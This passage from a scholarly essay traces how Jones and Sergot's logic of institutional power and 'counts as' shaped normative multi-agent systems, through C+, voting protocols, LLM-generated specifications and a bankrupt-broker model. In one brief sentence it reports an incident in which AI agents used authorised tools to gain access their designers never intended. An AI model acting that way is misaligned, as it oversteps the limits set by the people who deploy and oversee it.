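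Their version makes being married an ordinary fact, which is how most people talk about it, but it is awkward when two institutions disagree. If one country's rules include p → m and another's include p → ¬m, no situation in which the officer makes the declaration can satisfy both sets of rules. One would have to use a separate symbol for being married in each country, or apply only one country's rules. Jones and Sergot need neither workaround, because they can write D_s m ∧ D_t ¬m.

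### Acts and their lasting effects

Sileno and colleagues raise a different objection. A bidder at an auction raises a hand and then lowers it, but the bid remains. Let h stand for "the bidder's hand is up" and b for "the bidder's bid stands". From h ⇒_s b and h, we can derive D_s b. Once the hand is down, we can no longer derive that the bid stands, although the logic does not imply that it has lapsed. Likewise, a wedding takes a few minutes, and the logic does not determine whether the couple are still married the next day.

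A conditional works well in other cases, such as a bicycle counting as a vehicle, because a bicycle counts as one for as long as it is a bicycle. Sileno and colleagues accept conditionals for such cases, but they conclude that neither logical conditionals nor causal connectives can fully capture constitutive rules.

They use Petri nets for acts. These are diagrams in which tokens represent what is currently the case. A transition can fire when every place leading into it has a token. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places the transition leads to. Raising a hand could fire a transition that puts a token in the place for "bid". The token stays there after the hand goes down, until another transition removes it. Their notation combines Petri nets with ordinary logical rules for facts that do not involve change.

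Sileno and colleagues say that institutional facts supervene on the world outside the institution, which means that these facts cannot change unless something in that world changes. This is plausible but much weaker than a rule. It implies only that the bid could not have appeared without some outside event, and doesn't specify which one. They also say that they have not settled how supervenience applies when people change the rules.

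A defender of the 1996 logic could answer that "counts as" only has to specify what an act creates, and that a separate theory can cover how long the result lasts. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, offer a framework in which this could work. They build on a logic whose basic actions make statements true or false, and they distinguish between one action causing another and one action counting as another. If an action makes "the bid stands" true, the statement stays true until another action makes it false. So the objection shows that the 1996 logic is incomplete, but not that conditionals have no place in an account of institutional acts.

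Retroactive changes are harder to handle than a lowered hand. King, Dignum and Jonker describe a monarch who enacts a law requiring all fences to be white. Parliament then retroactively repeals the monarch's power to enact laws, which undoes the enactment. Whether the monarch's act created a duty last year therefore depends on what parliament does this year. Neither the 1996 conditional nor a token that stays in place until something removes it can represent this without being extended.

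### Is transitivity secure?

Jones and Sergot accept transitivity because of the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of "conventional generation", in which performing one act amounts, by convention, to performing another. Such acts form chains. In one that Yamada quotes from Searle, making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as entering into a contract, and entering into certain contracts counts as getting married.

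Yamada worries that each step in this chain may depend on a different type of context. The noises count as a sentence wherever people speak English, but the sentence makes a contract only in some of those places, and fewer still are settings for a wedding. Principle 5 strictly allows this chain only if the same institution s governs all three steps. As Yamada notes, Jones and Sergot treat s as an institution, so it is natural to hold it fixed. Holding s fixed protects the principle, but then the law of marriage needs its own rule about which noises count as which sentences.

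Transitivity causes trouble when rules have exceptions. Suppose that a minor's signature counts as signing a contract, and that signing a contract normally counts as taking on a debt, but not for minors. By transitivity, the minor's signature would count as taking on a debt. If rules hold only by default, the logic therefore has to drop transitivity. If rules have no exceptions, this case cannot arise, because "signing a contract counts as taking on a debt" is false.

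Governatori and Rotolo argue that a defeasible logic can include reflexivity (the principle that A counts as A) or transitivity, but not both, since together they would allow one to add conditions freely. By reflexivity, A ∧ C counts as A ∧ C, and so, by weakening the result, it counts as A. If A counts as B, then by transitivity A ∧ C counts as B. They keep reflexivity because they regard "counts as" as a form of classification. Jones and Sergot reject the weakening step used in this proof, so their logic does not require the same choice.

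Jones and Sergot have a stronger reason to avoid reflexivity. If A ⇒_s A were true for every A, the fact bridge would give A → D_s A for every A, so the institution s would recognise every fact. It would also recognise only facts. If A were false, ¬A would be true, so s would recognise ¬A and, by axiom D, could not also recognise A. D_s A would then be equivalent to A, and the logic could no longer distinguish what an institution recognises from what is the case.

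The following table is based on the comparison by Grossi and Jones. It includes an earlier defeasible logic that Governatori and Rotolo developed with Gelati and Sartor. Principles 1 to 4 hold in all four logics, so the table leaves them out. "Cumulative transitivity" is the inference from A ⇒ B and (A ∧ B) ⇒ C to A ⇒ C.

| Principle | Jones and Sergot | Classification | Proper classification | Gelati and colleagues |
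|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding a condition | No | Yes | No | No |
| Weakening the result | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Transitivity | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cumulative transitivity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Proper classification is not transitive. If it were, A would count as A whenever A counts as B and B counts as A. But "if A then A" is true in every context, so it cannot be specific to one, as proper classification requires.

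Transitivity is therefore reasonably secure for Jones and Sergot's purpose of describing how one act generates another under the exceptionless rules of a single institution. It is not a general law of "counts as", and even within one institution the rules must be worded carefully. If a deputy's signature counts as the registrar's, and the registrar's signature counts as registering a marriage, then the deputy can register marriages. That is the right result if the deputy may stand in for the registrar in everything. If the deputy may sign only receipts, the rule must be that the deputy's signature counts as the registrar's only on receipts.

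## Use in multi-agent systems

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, sometimes including people, that act independently and affect one another. It is open when different parties build the agents and no party can inspect another's. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) gives electronic marketplaces and virtual organisations as examples. The parties have conflicting goals, and an agent may well break the rules, either through a fault or because its owner gains from it.

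Designers of multi-agent systems had two reasons to take up Jones and Sergot's ideas. They cannot make outside agents comply, so they have to specify both what the agents ought to do and what happens when they don't. They also have to define what a message achieves. If a buyer's program sends the message "I accept", everyone has to agree on whether a contract now exists. The answer cannot depend on the program's internal state, because nobody can check it. The rules therefore have to specify which agents can create a contract, by which message and in what circumstances.

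### Sharing a processor

Artikis, Sergot and Pitt wrote rules of this kind in a form a computer can run. One language they used was C+, which describes how actions change a situation. Most facts in C+ persist until an action changes them, so a bid still stands after the bidder lowers their hand. A program called the Causal Calculator takes a C+ specification and works out what is true after a series of events, including who has which powers and permissions. It can also check whether something holds in every situation the rules allow.

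In Artikis's example, several agents share a processor. Agents called subjects request it, and a chair assigns it to one of them at a time. Any agent can send any message at any moment, but the message does not always work:

- A subject has the power to request the processor if it has no request pending. Without the power, its request has no effect, but there is no penalty, because requests are always permitted.
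- The chair has the power to assign the processor to the best candidate, for instance the first in the queue, when the processor is free. Assigning it to anyone else has no effect on access and earns the chair a sanction.
- The chair is not permitted to choose a subject who has had the last three turns. If that subject is the best candidate and the chair chooses it anyway, the subject gets the processor and the chair gets a sanction.

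If the best candidate has had the last three turns, these rules forbid the chair to choose that candidate and give it no power to choose another, so a chair that obeys them cannot choose anyone. A designer can avoid this by taking the three-turn limit into account when defining the best candidate. The Causal Calculator can help find such faults before the system runs.

### A vote to change the rules

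Artikis also lets the subjects change the rules while the system is running. One subject proposes a change and another seconds it. If nobody objects, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise there is a debate and a vote.

A subject has the power to propose new rules if they differ from the current ones, no vote on those rules is already under way, and the new rules pass certain consistency checks. For the proposal to be permitted, the change must also be small enough, by a numerical measure of the distance between the two sets of rules, and the system's expected performance under the new rules must reach a set minimum or be better than under the current ones.

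Artikis traces an example with six subjects:

1. Subjects 1, 2, 3 and 5 request the processor, in that order. The current rule is first come, first served, and changing it takes 75% of the votes.
2. Subjects 3 and 5 would prefer a random choice, since they are at the back of the queue. Subject 3 first proposes that a simple majority should be enough to change the rule. It has both the power and the permission to do this. Subject 1 objects, subject 5 seconds, and the proposal passes by five votes to one.
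3. Subject 5 proposes the random choice. It has the power to do so but not the permission, because the system would be expected to perform worse. The proposal is valid, and subject 5 loses its vote as a sanction.
4. Subject 3 seconds the proposal and subject 2 objects. The other five subjects vote three to two in favour, and the chair declares the change carried.
5. The chair assigns the processor to subject 3.

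A forbidden proposal therefore changed the rules, and the proposer's ally benefited. The sanction did not affect the result. With subject 5's vote, the proposal would have had four of six votes, enough for a simple majority but not enough under the old 75% rule.

The designer could have prevented this by making good expected performance a condition of the power to propose. Subject 5's proposal would then have had no effect. For each condition in a protocol, the designer must decide whether an act that fails it is void or only punishable. The designer cannot make that choice in a specification that represents only permission.

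### Counts-as between actions

Sergot (2004), in *(C+)++*, added "counts as" rules to C+. A C+ specification describes possible states and the transitions between them, where a transition is a step in which one or more actions take place. The new rules have the form "α counts as β if G", which means that in any state where G is true, every transition of type α is also of type β, and so has the effects of both. For example, a birth makes the parents happy. If either parent is a citizen, the birth also counts as an acquisition of citizenship, which makes the child a citizen.

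To define power, Sergot separates trying to do something from doing it. "X signals α" means that X attempts α, and "X : α" means that X succeeds. Then:

pow(X, α) = (X signals α) counts as (X : α)

When ten-year-old Jeremy offers to sell his father's car, he signals an offer but does not make one, because he lacks the power to make one. In Sergot's auction, a player who has not withdrawn and did not make the current bid has the power to raise it by up to a fixed maximum. To let Bob bid for Charles, it is enough to add a rule that Bob's signalling a raise counts as Charles's signalling it. Whether the bid is valid then depends on Charles's power.

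Permission is a separate part of the language. Sergot colours permitted states and transitions green and the others red, and requires that a green transition from a green state never lead to a red one. One surprising consequence is that if a republic forbids the children of Adam and Eve to be citizens, and Adam is a citizen, then Adam and Eve are also forbidden to have a child, because the birth would make the child a citizen.

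The language covers less than the 1996 logic. It relates only actions, so it cannot express that a chess position counts as checkmate. It also has only one institution, so it cannot represent two countries that disagree about a marriage. Transitivity is not built in, because it is hard to express in the theory behind C+, but if a counts as b and b counts as c, every transition of type a is still one of type c.

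The specification has one odd result. If raising a hand counts as starting a race, and the race cannot start because the runners are not ready, the specification implies that the starter cannot raise a hand. Sergot replies that the rule is wrong, since raising a hand counts as starting the race only when the runners are ready. A defender of the 1996 logic could give the same answer about marriages under threat, but it works better here because C+ lets a programmer write the conditions for "counts as" in a general rule with exceptions, without listing every exception in the rule itself.

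### Norms as beliefs and goals

To combine constitutive and regulative rules in a single model, Boella and van der Torre's *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems* describes the normative system as if it were an agent, with constitutive rules as its "beliefs" and regulative rules as its "goals". In context C, p counts as q when q follows from p and C by the system's belief rules. These beliefs and goals are public, and exist only because the agents collectively attribute them to the system. The metaphor lets an agent predict whether it will face a sanction, as a player predicts an opponent's next move.

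Their example is a law about fenced fields, written in two ways. In the first version, nobody may enter a fenced field, except that people may enter one close to a river. In the second, a fenced field counts as property unless it is close to a river, and nobody may enter property. They show that the same acts are violations under both versions.

The second version needs extra rules but is easier to change. To make inherited fields count as property too, the legislature adds one constitutive rule and leaves the ban on trespassing unchanged. Boella and van der Torre compare this to abstract data types in programming, which let a programmer change how a program stores its data without rewriting the parts that use the data.

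The two versions are equivalent only for trespassing. If the law also taxed property, the owner of a fenced field by the river would escape the tax under the second version. Boella and van der Torre note that saying a field is not property is different from saying it is property people may enter.

Like Jones and Sergot, they reject the principle that A counts as A, because a fence is a physical fact and not a legal category. Unlike Jones and Sergot, they allow conditions to be added to a rule, and they rank rules to handle exceptions such as the river. The word "belief" is somewhat misleading, because the normative system's "belief" that a field is someone's property makes it their property, so it cannot be false in the way an ordinary belief can.

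### The dispute over simplification

In 2012, Jones, Artikis and Pitt complained that computer scientists often simplify social concepts without first analysing them. Their example for power is a 2010 model by Oren, Luck and Miles. It represents a power as a list of items, including the "mandators" item, which identifies the agents who hold the power. If this item is professor(x), any professor can exercise the power, for instance to oblige a student to write a conference paper.

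Jones and colleagues object that only the English gloss on the word "mandators", not the model itself, explains what it means to be able to exercise a power. They accept that designers will probably have to simplify, because a program has to produce answers in a reasonable time. But nobody can tell what the simplification leaves out without a fuller analysis to compare it with.

They recommend starting with an analysis in a formal language such as modal logic, without worrying about computation. The designer then simplifies the analysis into a language that a computer can run, such as C+, and builds the system from that. The second step can also add detail, such as time and the means by which someone brings a result about, which a philosopher may be able to ignore but a programmer usually cannot.

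The complaint is fair as a point about method, and Sergot's report on (C+)++ is a good example of what they want, because it compares the language with the 1996 logic and explains what is missing. It is less clear how much harm the simple model does, since the extended abstract by Jones, Artikis and Pitt gives no case in which the model produces a wrong answer. A list of mandators may be enough if a university's system only has to check whether the sender of an instruction is a professor, but not if it must also distinguish a void instruction from a valid one that the professor was forbidden to give.

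Artikis reports that the Causal Calculator can become inefficient on large systems. The event calculus is an alternative that tracks events efficiently, but Artikis's version cannot be used to prove general properties of the rules or to plan.

### Specifications written by language models

The Run-Time Event Calculus, a later version of the Event Calculus, can process a continuous stream of messages. People who know the application often lack the expertise to write rules for it. *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, September 2026) presents genRTEC, a method in which a large language model writes the rules from short descriptions in ordinary language.

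One of their protocols governs a debate between a proponent and an opponent. A proper concession made at the wrong time is objectionable, but it still takes effect unless someone objects. It is therefore more like a contract obtained by fraud, which stands until the victim challenges it, than a wedding performed by an impostor.

Kouvaras and colleagues tested leading language models on protocols for e-commerce, voting and debate, and on four other applications. They measured how closely the models' rules matched rules written by experts, which indicates how much correction the generated rules would need. They also measured the accuracy of the rules' conclusions on real and synthetic data, and how much slower the rules ran than the experts' versions. The generated rules were highly accurate and ran about as efficiently as the handwritten ones.

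This makes it easier to turn an analysis into a program, but someone still has to supply the analysis. If a description does not separate power from permission, a faithful translation will not either. The comparison with experts' rules would not reveal the problem if the experts had made the same simplification.

### The bankrupt broker

Marino and colleagues, writing in October 2026, are concerned with AI agents as well as brokers. They mention a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the platform Hugging Face as a sign that agents can use authorised tools to gain access their designers never intended.

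In their model of the broker's case, a Petri net represents what each party can do, and a separate list records current powers and duties. Events can add or remove items from the list. The owner's instruction to sell adds a duty to sell, and the broker's bankruptcy removes the power to sell.

A design is aligned if it meets two conditions in every situation it can reach. First, an agent must have the power to perform any act that it can perform. This condition is not met if the bankrupt broker can still sell the goods. Second, an agent that has a power or duty must be able to act on it, now or later. A design violates this condition if an agent has a duty to sell goods that the creditor has seized.

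Marino and colleagues allow only repairs that take something away, since granting the bankrupt broker a new power would legalise the fault. They prove that, under this restriction, the two failures need different kinds of repair. Changing the list cannot stop the broker from selling, so the designer has to change the process. In their solution, bankruptcy uses up the token that a sale requires. For a duty that nobody can fulfil, the rules must change to end the duty when the broker goes bankrupt. The repaired design must still allow the goods to be sold, the owner to end the arrangement and the creditor to seize the goods. Without this requirement, a design in which nobody can do anything would pass.

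The first repair is regimentation, so it works only where the system controls every way of selling the goods. The first condition also seems too strict for many open systems. Artikis's protocol would not meet it, because any agent can send any message whether or not it has the power. But this does little harm there, because a message sent without power does not achieve its result.

The two models differ here because they give power different roles. For Jones and Sergot, an agent's power makes the act count. In the model by Marino and colleagues, an event changes the list of powers and duties whether or not the agent had the power to act. If the bankrupt broker sells the goods, the sale removes the duty to sell, just as a solvent broker's sale would. Power in this model only determines whether an act was legitimate, so it works much like permission.

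### Did the two papers found the field?

The 1993 chapter and the 1996 paper are sometimes treated as the origin of research on normative multi-agent systems. The evidence is strongest for the logic of "counts as", where Grossi and Jones credit the 1996 paper with prompting nearly all later work. Jones co-wrote that paper, but others support the claim indirectly. Boella and van der Torre, like several of the critics discussed above, present their model partly as an alternative to the 1996 logic, and Marino and colleagues still cite the paper for their definition of institutional power.

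The 1993 chapter gave the field a definition of its subject. Artikis uses that definition to describe open systems, and Noriega and colleagues credit the chapter with the distinction between regimentation and regulation.

But multiagent deontic logic as a whole has other roots. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, describe it as combining reasoning about norms with interaction between agents, which connects deontic logic to game theory. They list constitutive norms among fifteen challenges. Boella and van der Torre also draw on Searle, on the social theory of Cristiano Castelfranchi and on input/output logic, in which norms are rules that turn a description of a situation into a list of obligations.

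Artikis discusses three more practical traditions. In law-governed interaction, software monitors agents, blocks forbidden actions and enforces obligations. Electronic institutions are software environments with rules for how agents interact. Commitment protocols define messages by the commitments they create. In Artikis's own work, agents can change the rules, a feature that comes from Gerhard Brewka's research on debates whose participants can argue about the rules.

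Power has also had less influence on software than on logic. Marino and colleagues say the frameworks still under active development mostly concern obligations and permissions and neglect power. They have a reason to emphasise this gap because they are trying to fill it, but they also name exceptions, including the languages InstAL and eFLINT. Jones and Sergot can therefore reasonably be credited with founding the formal study of "counts as" and supplying much of the vocabulary for normative multi-agent systems, but not with founding the whole field.
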